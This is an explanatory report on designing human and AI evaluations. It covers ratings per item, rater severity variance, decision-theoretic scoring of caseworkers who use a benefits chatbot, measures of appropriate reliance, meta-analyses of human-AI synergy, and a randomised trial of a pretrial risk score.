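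*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) explains why extra ratings per item help some metrics more than others, even on the same data. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, so A has the lower error and wins the item. A slightly different set of raters might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still win, so extra ratings add little to a count of wins. The same change would alter an average of the errors, which extra ratings make more stable.

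The high numbers of ratings per item in *Forest vs Tree* are also partly due to its simulator. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 120 per comment, covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250, at 240 per tweet, covers one. So few items can suffice because the simulator adds the same proportion of noise to model B on every item. A real chatbot may fail only when a citizen has a deadline, and eight questions could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected data. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of a significant difference, one rating per item was best for accuracy on all five datasets.

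Riley and colleagues' advice has limits too. They compared only one rating with two, used expert raters, and studied rankings of systems, not their absolute quality. They also cite earlier work in which crowd workers' scores for translations correlated well with the standard only with at least 15 ratings per item.

Such recommendations are hard to check directly, because a team can't tell whether 20 ratings are enough without collecting many more. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 ratings each, but notes that most benchmarks have only three to five per item.

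### When the same people rate many items

So far, the calculations have assumed that each rating comes from a different person. In practice, one person rates many items and brings the same severity to all of them. If *R* raters share the work, the variance of the average becomes approximately

σ²ᵢ / *N* + σ²ₛ / *R* + σ²ₑ / (*NK*)

where σ²ₛ is the variance in severity between raters and σ²ₑ is what remains of the variation between ratings. More items do nothing to the middle term, so only more raters can reduce it.

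This approach comes from generalizability theory, which splits measurement error into components such as raters, items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes how a decision study then uses these components to predict the precision of each possible design. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the approach to language models as judges. In his simulations, confidence intervals that left out the variation between judges and prompts contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the omitted error stayed the same size. The same arithmetic applies to human raters.

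Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this affects rating budgets. They resampled real ratings in two ways, either drawing raters separately for each item or keeping track of who had rated what. For the toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, tracking raters increased the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. For the chatbot conversations, each rated by all 123 raters, the budget for comparing splits of answers stayed at 1,000 ratings, but the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100.

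The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Each toxic comment had only five raters, so a simulated study with 20 ratings per comment had to reuse their answers. The follow-up also weakens the advice to use few ratings per item for accuracy. On the chatbot conversations, 40 ratings per item worked best whether or not the researchers tracked raters, while *Forest vs Tree* found that one was best. The difference may come from how the two studies simulated the data. A team whose budget depends on the number of ratings per item should run a simulation on its own pilot ratings.

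### Choosing the numbers for the benefits chatbot

The agency first decides that only the pass rate and the average clarity score across all questions must be precise, so it doesn't need a reliable score for each reply. It can't estimate either result from its earlier pilot ratings because it chose the replies in that pilot for their difficulty. It therefore runs one more pilot on 30 unused questions drawn at random, and excludes those questions from the main study.

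For the factual questions, one officer per reply is best according to the formula, which assumes that mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. But officers are more likely to overlook a missing deadline than to mark a deadline as missing when it is there. Suppose each officer overlooks 10% of failing replies and never fails a good one. If 89% of replies should pass, a single officer per reply would report a pass rate of about 90.1% on average. With two officers, and a senior officer who settles their disagreements correctly, a failing reply passes only if both officers overlook it. If their mistakes are independent, this happens to 1% of failing replies, and the reported rate averages about 89.1%. The agency therefore keeps *K* = 2.

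The agency then chooses *N*. It will open the chatbot to the public only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the pass rate is above 90%. In the pilot, 28 of the 30 replies pass, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98%. That range is too wide to base *N* on, so the agency calculates what would happen at two plausible pass rates.

| Replies | Passes needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 93% | Chance of success if the true rate is 95% |
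|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 143 | 17% | 52% |
| 300 | 281 | 38% | 88% |
| 600 | 555 | 72% | over 99% |

These figures are for simple random samples. The agency's sample includes extra urgent questions that get little weight in the overall rate, so its 300 replies are only about as informative as 263 drawn at random. That lowers the chances to about 33% and 83%. Doubling the sample would take another 50 hours of officers' time at five minutes per rating. The head of benefits keeps *N* = 300 because a chatbot with a true rate of 93% that narrowly misses the threshold can still help staff. Without that fallback, the extra 50 hours would probably be worth it.

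For ratings of clarity, differences in raters' severity matter most. In the pilot, several claimants rate each reply, and the agency divides the earlier between-rating variance of 0.7 into 0.25 for severity and 0.45 for everything else. The table compares designs for 300 replies.

| Claimants | Replies per claimant | Total ratings | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 600 | ±0.18 |
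| 75 | 8 | 600 | ±0.14 |
| 80 | 15 | 1,200 | ±0.13 |

Without the severity term, the agency would have reported a margin of ±0.09 for 600 ratings. Collecting those ratings from 75 claimants gives nearly as narrow a margin as collecting twice as many from 80, so the agency lowers its limit from 15 replies per claimant to eight. The variance estimates come from a small pilot, so the agency repeats the calculation with the severity variance doubled. The margin for 75 claimants rises to ±0.18, which the head of benefits accepts.

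If developers later ask which replies confuse people, two ratings per reply won't be enough to answer, because their average has a reliability of only 0.46. A reliability of 0.75 requires seven ratings per reply, or more if the pilot overestimated ρ₁. The agency could afford that for 50 replies but not for all 300.

The agency writes the numbers of items and raters into the specification before the main ratings begin. Each extra check gives a chatbot that isn't good enough another chance to pass by luck, so the agency shouldn't just rate another 50 replies and check again if the chatbot misses the threshold by one. If the agency wants the option of a second batch, it has to set the size of that batch in advance and require a stricter result at each check.

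## Defining the decision that people will be judged on

So far, the agency has asked people to rate the chatbot's replies. If the pass rate is too low for public use, the head of benefits may still give the chatbot to staff, and its value will depend on what they do with its advice. To measure that value, the agency needs a standard for a good decision. Judging decisions by how they turned out blames people for bad luck and credits them for good luck. The agency's claims, costs and error rates below are invented.

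### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose the chatbot reads each new claim, advises whether the claimant qualifies, and labels its confidence as high, medium or low. A caseworker then either accepts the advice or checks the claim by hand. A check loses 2 points for staff time and always reveals any error in the advice. An uncaught error loses 10 points. To keep the example simple, the caseworker learns nothing else about the claim unless she checks it.

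Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, use statistical decision theory and information economics to define a decision problem. It has five parts:

- an uncertain state, θ: the advice is either right or wrong
- a signal, *v*: the information the caseworker sees, here the advice and its confidence label
- a joint distribution, π(*v*, θ): how often each signal occurs together with each state
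- a set of actions, *a*: pass or check
- a scoring rule, *S*(*a*, θ): the score for each action in each state

The agency estimates the joint distribution from 1,000 past claims that staff have checked.

| Confidence label | Claims | Wrong advice | Chance of error | Expected cost of passing | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 2 |
| Medium | 300 | 45 | 15% | 1.5 | 2 |
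| Low | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4 | 2 |

Before the caseworker sees a label, she should put the chance of an error at 10%, the overall rate. This is her prior belief. Once she sees the label, she should update it by Bayes' rule:

*q*(θ) = π(*v*, θ) / Σ π(*v*, θ′)

The sum runs over all possible states θ′. For a medium label, the chance of an error is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.255) = 0.15. The best action is the one with the highest expected score under this updated belief:

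*a** = arg maxₐ Σ *q*(θ) *S*(*a*, θ)

If *q* is the chance of an error, passing has an expected score of −10*q* and checking always scores −2, so checking is better when *q* is above 0.2. The caseworker should check low-confidence claims and pass the rest.

The scoring rule determines the probability at which the best decision changes. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a traveller decides whether to book a flight. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while not booking scores −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. Booking has the higher expected score when the chance of a delay is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

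### Why outcomes alone misjudge people

A caseworker who passes a medium-confidence claim has made the right decision, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Passing loses 1.5 points on average, checking loses 2, and she knew nothing that distinguished this claim from the other 299.

Over all 1,000 claims, a caseworker who always takes the best action will pass 60 errors and check 60 claims whose advice was right, which looks like 120 mistakes in hindsight. A colleague who passes everything without looking makes only 100. The colleague has higher accuracy, 90% compared with 88%, but her decisions lose 1,000 points while the careful caseworker's lose 800.

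Counting the costs correctly removes this unfairness, but luck still affects the scores. Among caseworkers who each pass 20 medium-confidence claims, about 4% will miss no errors and about 7% will miss six or more, even though they all decided equally well. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each decision on its expected cost, given what the caseworker saw.

The evaluator also needs to know the best attainable score. A caseworker who knew which 100 claims were wrong would check only those and lose 200 points, but nobody can do that from the labels. Using the labels as well as possible, a caseworker would lose 800 points, compared with 1,000 for someone who acts on the prior alone. The labels are therefore worth 200 points, and a caseworker who loses 900 has captured half of that value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same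 way, as the expected loss a person would avoid by using it optimally.

The attainable score also depends on how the chatbot words its advice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) calculates the best result possible for a decision-maker who sees only the model's words and knows how often each wording occurs with each outcome. Suppose the agency's chatbot replaced both the medium and the low label with "this may need a look". Claims described this way would have an 85 in 400 chance of error, just above 0.2, so a caseworker should check all 400. The total loss would be 950 points, and the wording would remove three-quarters of the labels' value even if caseworkers made no mistakes.

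### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. The agency's caseworkers therefore need to know how much a check and a missed error each cost, and how likely the advice is to be wrong at each label. The agency can state these error rates directly. It could instead say that a medium label appears on 45% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, but then caseworkers would also need to know that 10% of all advice is wrong.

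Stating the AI's overall accuracy is not enough. Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which participants learn that a model predicts flight delays with 80% accuracy and see its confidence in each prediction. Nobody tells them how common delays are, or whether the confidence figure takes into account which outcome the model predicted.

This omission could matter at the agency. Suppose medium-confidence advice is wrong 5% of the time when the chatbot says a claimant qualifies and 35% of the time when it says she doesn't. If a third of this advice is negative, the average is still 15%. Caseworkers who know only the average should pass all the advice, while those who know both rates should check the negative advice. It would be unfair to fault the first group for not checking the negative advice, because they had no reason to.

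The information also has to be true of the cases in the study. Hullman and colleagues found that some studies gave participants inaccurate information, most often by quoting a model's accuracy on one set of cases and then showing them cases on which its accuracy was different. The agency would make this mistake if it quoted the 10% error rate but filled the study with difficult claims, and caseworkers who believed the agency would then check too little.

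Practice claims with known answers can help caseworkers grasp the rates. Feedback after each decision also helps, but slowly, because 20 typical claims contain only about two errors. If the agency gives feedback, it has to account for changes in caseworkers' beliefs during the study.

### Matching the pay to the score

Participants need to know the scoring rule even if their pay doesn't depend on it, because otherwise they must guess what counts as a good decision. If the agency pays a bonus, the bonus should follow the same rule as the analysis. Suppose the agency pays for every decision that looks right in hindsight. Checking then earns more than passing only when the chance of an error is above 50%, so caseworkers earn most by passing everything. An analyst who applies the deductions of 2 and 10 points would conclude that the caseworkers trust the chatbot too much, when they had only followed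 the incentive.

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how researchers paid crowd workers in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions. Of these papers, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only five discussed how the researchers explained the payment. One study paid a $5 bonus to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. That rule treats all mistakes alike and gives participants who are safely above 65% little reason to keep trying. In another, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone.

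The evidence in the review is unclear on how much bonuses change behaviour. One study found that rewards affected overreliance on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust, though it tested only a small range. Bonuses may also fail because using the information earns people so little. At the agency, using the labels saves an average of 0.2 points per claim, or 10 points over 50 claims. If each point is worth five cents, a caseworker who ignores every label loses only 50 cents. The agency can find this out before the study by simulating caseworkers who use the labels perfectly and others who ignore them.

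### How often studies meet this standard

Hullman and colleagues applied their definition to a random sample of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Seven measured only perceptions or personal reactions, such as opinions of recommended music. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants a well-defined problem, three of them in only some conditions. Twenty-five did not, and four gave too little detail to tell.

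Only seven of the 39 studies analysed responses with the rule they had used to pay people. According to the published coding table, four of those seven also had a well-defined problem in every condition. Even four may be too many, because the table lists one of them as paying everyone the same amount, and a rule that scores every answer equally can't show that some answers were worse.

The exact counts are uncertain because two authors each coded about half the studies and discussed only the difficult ones, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. But even if all four unclear studies had given participants enough information, the total would be only 14 of 39. Studies since 2021 may be better.

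The other studies can still be informative. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI and those with it are more accurate, the AI caused the improvement. But the researchers can't conclude that either group decided badly, because participants may have been solving a different problem from the one in the analysis.

### Where a decision goes wrong

When the problem is well defined, researchers can ask where a participant lost points. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss, shown here with examples from the agency.

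| Source of loss | Example | Question that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | She thinks the chatbot is almost never wrong | Before the first claim: "In how many of 100 claims is the advice wrong?" |
| Reading the signal | She overlooks the confidence label | "Which label did this claim have?" |
| Updating the belief | She sees a low label but hardly changes her estimate | "How likely is an error in this claim?" |
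| Choosing an action | She thinks an error is 40% likely but passes the claim | Compare her estimate with her action |

If a caseworker passes a low-confidence claim, the expected loss is 4 points instead of 2, but her action doesn't show why she passed it. If she thinks the chance of an error is 10%, passing was sensible given her belief, and she needs better information about the chatbot. If she thinks it is 40%, she needs help weighing the possible losses.

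The agency has to reward honest estimates. It can do so with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, charges a caseworker the squared difference between her stated probability, *r*, and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If she believes that the chance of an error is *q*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

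The expected penalty is smallest when *r* = *q*. If the agency penalized the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a caseworker who believed the probability was 15% would do best to report 0%.

People sometimes hold better beliefs than their choices suggest. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a probability and as a yes/no decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that people did better on the probabilities than on the yes/no decisions. No single probability cut-off explained how participants reached their yes/no decisions.

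These diagnoses are tentative. A caseworker who misunderstood the instructions can show any of the four losses, so the agency should first test whether caseworkers understand the task. Asking for a probability may also make caseworkers think harder, so the agency could ask only half of them for one and compare the two groups' decisions. Hullman and colleagues leave open when researchers can reliably separate the four losses.

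People who seem careless may also be sensibly saving effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models rational people for whom gathering information takes effort. In the model, AI advice can make final decisions worse because people stop looking for information before the advice is accurate enough to replace what they would have found. This can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as right and wrong advice, but it can when a claim may have several different faults. The paper is theoretical and recommends that evaluators measure how people gather information as well as what they decide. The agency could record which documents caseworkers open with and without the chatbot's advice.

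### Appropriate reliance on the AI

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was a sensible strategy.

Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition of reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But most of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which seems like too much reliance.

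Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often people choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ)

Here *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation and *y*ᴴ is the person's own judgement before seeing it. The appropriate level is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between *y*ᴬᴵ and *y*ᴴ to maximise the expected score. A person over-relies on the AI if their γ is above this level and under-relies on it if their γ is below.

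Suppose a caseworker assesses claims herself before seeing the chatbot's advice, and disagrees with it on 100 of them. The chatbot is right on 48 of the 60 ordinary claims but only 12 of the 40 that involve irregular income. Her own assessment is right on the rest. She then follows the chatbot on 50 ordinary claims and 20 irregular ones. If its mistakes are spread evenly within each group, the results are as follows.

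| Strategy | Claims where she follows the chatbot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own judgement | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the chatbot | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal choice by type of claim | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal choice if she must follow it 70 times | 70 | 72 |
| Her actual choices | 70 | 62 |

Choosing well between the two judgements could add 16 correct decisions to the 60 she would get by always following the chatbot, but she gains only two. Following the chatbot too often loses her four (76 − 72), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Choosing the wrong claims on which to follow it loses her another ten (72 − 62), which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the possible gain of 16, which gives 25% and 62.5%. A general warning to trust the chatbot less would address the smaller loss, but she mainly needs to learn that it struggles with irregular income.

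The usual definition would treat each of the 24 times she followed wrong advice as over-reliance, but even the ideal decision-maker would follow wrong advice 12 times.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that people did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly, and far less than following it on the wrong questions.

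The size of that loss is less certain. When every case is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treated the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight and exaggerates what people could have achieved. They report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

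If poor discrimination is the main problem, people need help to recognise bad advice. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the advice. A route drawn through a maze does this because anyone can trace it, but a list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually doesn't. By that argument, the agency's chatbot should quote the rule it applied and the income figure it used, so that a caseworker can compare them with the claim.

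### When the odds are unknown and the costs disputed

Real decisions rarely come with known probabilities or an agreed scoring rule. A caseworker doesn't know that medium-confidence advice is wrong 15% of the time, and two managers may never agree that a missed error should carry a 10-point penalty. A study that supplies these numbers could measure how well people solve a problem they don't face at work.

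Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving the numbers out doesn't make a study realistic, because participants don't bring their real goals into an experiment and each has to guess what the researchers want. They also stress that the ideal decision-maker is a standard for comparison, which they don't expect people to match.

The reply justifies defining the problem before blaming anyone, but a well-defined problem can still be irrelevant. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a hypothetical study of election forecasts, participants choose whether to vote, and they earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and, though participants aren't told, doesn't affect the result, so there is no best choice. If researchers charged for voting and explained how the simulation works, there would be a best choice, but it would be never to vote, and they would learn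 little about real elections.

People who disagree about costs can often still agree on which decisions are right. At the agency, the best actions stay the same for any threshold between 0.15 and 0.40. If a check costs 2 points, a missed error can cost from 5 to about 13.3 points without changing which decisions count as right. Managers who put the cost of a missed error at 6 and 12 points can therefore use the same answer key. Only a manager who puts it above 13.3 would want caseworkers to check medium-confidence claims too.

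A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extends this idea to comparisons between sources of information, such as two AI models. It calculates the value of each source at every possible threshold. If one source is at least as valuable as the other at every threshold, it is the better source however the different errors are weighted. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. Doctors, for instance, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients.

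Similar checks are necessary when the probabilities are unknown. The agency's records give a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 11% to 19.5% for medium-confidence advice and 31% to 50% for low-confidence advice. Neither interval includes the 20% threshold, so the agency can be reasonably confident about which action is best in each case. If an interval did include the threshold, the agency shouldn't count either action as a mistake. It also has to estimate the rates again whenever the developers change the chatbot.

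To make the losses stated in the study realistic, the agency can first ask caseworkers and managers what they lose when they make a check or miss an error. A caseworker may still behave differently at her desk, where her manager counts the claims she closes each day and a missed error may not surface for months. Because the study can only show whether she is able to use the chatbot's advice well, the agency also has to look at how she uses it in her ordinary work.

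## Comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI

The agency can now judge whether a caseworker used the chatbot's advice well. Before it gives the chatbot to every caseworker, it also needs to know how well the caseworkers and the chatbot each decide alone. The agency's figures are still invented, but we now assume that caseworkers can make mistakes even when they assess a claim by hand.

### Why one comparison is not enough

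Suppose caseworkers decide 80% of claims correctly on their own and 86% with a chatbot's advice, while the advice is right for 90% of claims. If the agency only compares caseworkers with and without the chatbot, it will find a gain of six percentage points and keep the arrangement. It won't notice that following the advice every time would have raised accuracy by ten. Out of 1,000 claims, the chatbot gets 100 wrong. Caseworkers correct 40 of those mistakes but also overturn 80 correct recommendations, which leaves 860 correct decisions instead of the 900 they would get by always following the advice.

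In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" when people with an AI score higher on average than people alone, and "human–AI synergy" when they score higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone.

The most accurate chatbot greatly improved the scores of SNAP caseworkers in Los Angeles but scored even higher on its own, so there was a lot of augmentation but no synergy.

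A combination of people and AI may be worth keeping even if it is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may prevent rare but very harmful errors, which average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the 40 mistakes that caseworkers correct are wrongful refusals, at 10 points each, and the 80 they introduce are small overpayments, at 1 point each. Caseworkers then save a net 320 points. At 2 points per check, that offsets 160 hand checks, so the combination does better than the AI alone only if caseworkers check fewer than 160 claims.

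The law may also require a person to oversee the AI. Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 14 of its AI Act will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them.

To measure the chatbot alone, the agency runs the same version on the same claims and scores it by the same rule. The chatbot should also get only the information it would have in real use. If claimants normally describe their own circumstances, a chatbot tested on complete case files will look better than it is, because real claimants leave things out.

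### What to randomise

The simplest trial randomly assigns half the caseworkers to use the chatbot and half to work without ever seeing its advice. The drawback is that the results are noisy, because some caseworkers are much more accurate than others. Suppose their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 60 caseworkers each decide 24 claims. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 6 points, as large as the gain the agency hopes to detect.

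If each caseworker instead decides 12 claims with the chatbot and 12 without, her general ability cancels out. For the same number of decisions, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, assuming the chatbot helps everyone equally. The agency randomises which condition comes first, so that practice and tiredness affect both about equally.

Randomizing the order doesn't remove spillover, which occurs when advice in one condition changes decisions in the other. A caseworker might learn from the chatbot to look for irregular income, and keep doing so when she works alone. Suppose unassisted accuracy is 80% for caseworkers who start alone but 84% for those who have already used the chatbot, while assisted accuracy is 86% for both groups. The measured gain is 6 points for the first group and 2 for the second, and the average of 4 understates how much the chatbot helps someone new to it. The agency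 can check for spillover by comparing the groups on their first 12 claims only, but the margin of error is then wider again.

Caseworkers who see the same claims in both conditions may remember their earlier answers, so the agency draws a different random set of claims for each condition.

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.74 standard deviations when the same people worked in both conditions, and by 0.52 when separate groups did. The design could explain this difference, but researchers may also choose different designs for different kinds of task.

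The agency could also randomise claims within its ordinary service, showing the chatbot's advice for half of them. This works even with a single decision-maker and real consequences, but it is the design most prone to spillover, because the same person handles both assisted and unassisted claims. If what she learns from the advice improves her unassisted decisions, the trial will underestimate the chatbot's benefit. Randomising whole offices avoids this, but ten offices provide much less information than thousands of claims.

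### Answers before advice, and behaviour over time

The agency can also ask a caseworker to decide each claim before she sees the advice, then let her revise her decision. To measure reliance, the agency needs to know which decisions she changed and whether she was right to change them, and this method records both.

However, the answers she gives before seeing the advice are a doubtful substitute for those of an unassisted group. She may put less effort into a decision she expects to revise. Committing to an answer first may also make her resist good advice, or help her notice bad advice that would otherwise have anchored her judgement. This kind of trial measures the chatbot's effect as a second opinion, so if caseworkers will see the advice first in practice, the agency should test that arrangement too. It can randomly assign caseworkers to work alone, to see the advice first, or to answer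 before seeing it.

One session may also be a poor guide to later behaviour. Suppose that in the first session caseworkers correct 40 of the chatbot's 100 wrong recommendations and overturn 80 of its 900 correct ones. Three months later they trust it more, so they correct only 20 and overturn only 30. Accuracy has risen from 86% to 89%, but caseworkers now catch half as many errors, which is a worse result if the agency kept them mainly to catch errors.

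The agency therefore repeats the trial over several months with the same version of the chatbot, and reports corrected mistakes separately from introduced ones. At the end, everyone decides some claims without the chatbot. If unassisted accuracy has fallen among the chatbot's users but not in the group that never had it, that would suggest the users are losing skill.

### Where combinations gained and lost

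Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the combination. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

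| Comparisons | Combination against people alone | Combination against the better of people or AI |
|---|---|---|
| All (370) | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone (249) | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone (121) | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks (336) | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (34) | +0.52 | +0.19 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better. When people alone did better than AI alone, both columns show the same comparison, and the figures differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data. A separate analysis of those 121 effects gives 0.39 for both.

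Creation tasks, such as writing a text, have open-ended answers. The gain on them might be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

Two experiments with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI perform better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which is plausible but untested. People and the AI may also have made different mistakes on the birds, which would let each correct more of the other's.

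Part of the average loss may come from defining the baseline as whichever scores higher, people alone or the AI alone. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer in a small experiment has often been lucky, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

Results also varied widely around the average. In 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks (44%), people with AI were more accurate than both people alone and AI alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision.

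Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, a model predicted which images it would classify more reliably than a person, classified those, and left the rest to a person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, which scored lower than the summaries people wrote alone (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7). Dividing the work can help, but three experiments are too few to show how often it does.

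### What later experiments add

The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Just over half the effects (198) came from deep learning models, and 65 came from "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which researchers faked the AI. The same team has since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

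Although the systems had changed, the pattern was almost the same. The loss is much less certain than the gain, because only 54 experiments reported how the AI did alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The gain may be overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures, and the 2024 analysis found the same warning sign.

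Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. Neither result shows cause and effect, because experiments with explanations may differ from others in many ways. The team also did not correct for the number of factors it tested.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company recheck samples of 30, which found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring, but the samples were small and two models can miss the same errors. Because the papers had to be peer reviewed, many of the experiments probably tested models that were no longer current by October 2026.

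The agency can't predict from either analysis how its own caseworkers will do. But if the chatbot is clearly better at the task than the caseworkers, the agency should expect caseworkers using the chatbot to do worse than the chatbot alone. It needs the chatbot's own score to find out whether the chatbot is better.

### When a decision hides the outcome

All these comparisons need a right answer for each case, but the decision itself can make that answer impossible to observe. The agency may eventually discover that it paid someone who didn't qualify, but it may never discover that it wrongly refused someone, because that person may never come back.

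A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomising which cases the judge receives AI advice on partly solves it.

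Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases with a risk score and 1,000 without, chosen at random. The figures are invented.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 600 | 580 |
| Released, new offence | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 250 | 280 |

With the score, the judge releases ten fewer people who go on to offend. Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. The judge needlessly imposes cash bail on *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 580 with it. The score therefore leads to 20 more needless cash bails, although we can't tell which cash bails were needless or how many there were in total.

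Whether the score helped depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a harmful release. If it is ℓ times as bad, using the score changes the total loss by −10 + 20ℓ, so the judge does better with the score only if ℓ is below one half.

This reasoning requires that the score affect outcomes only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told people their scores and this changed their behaviour. Seeing the score in one case must also not affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such spillover less likely.

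Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case. Cases where they agree don't affect the comparison. If the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, the outcome shows which was right. The uncertainty comes from people the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. The true difference must lie between the result if all of them would have offended and the result if none would have. Only 89 of the 943 real cases that the judge decided without the score were of this kind, so these limits can be narrow enough to be useful.

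### What the court trial found

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases.

Judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. But seeing it did not significantly change how often they made either kind of error, needless cash bail or harmful release, for any of the three outcomes. The algorithm alone was harsher than the judges and would have imposed needless cash bail more often. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judges over the algorithm if a needless cash bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a harmful release. For violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 was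 enough. The data did not clearly favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

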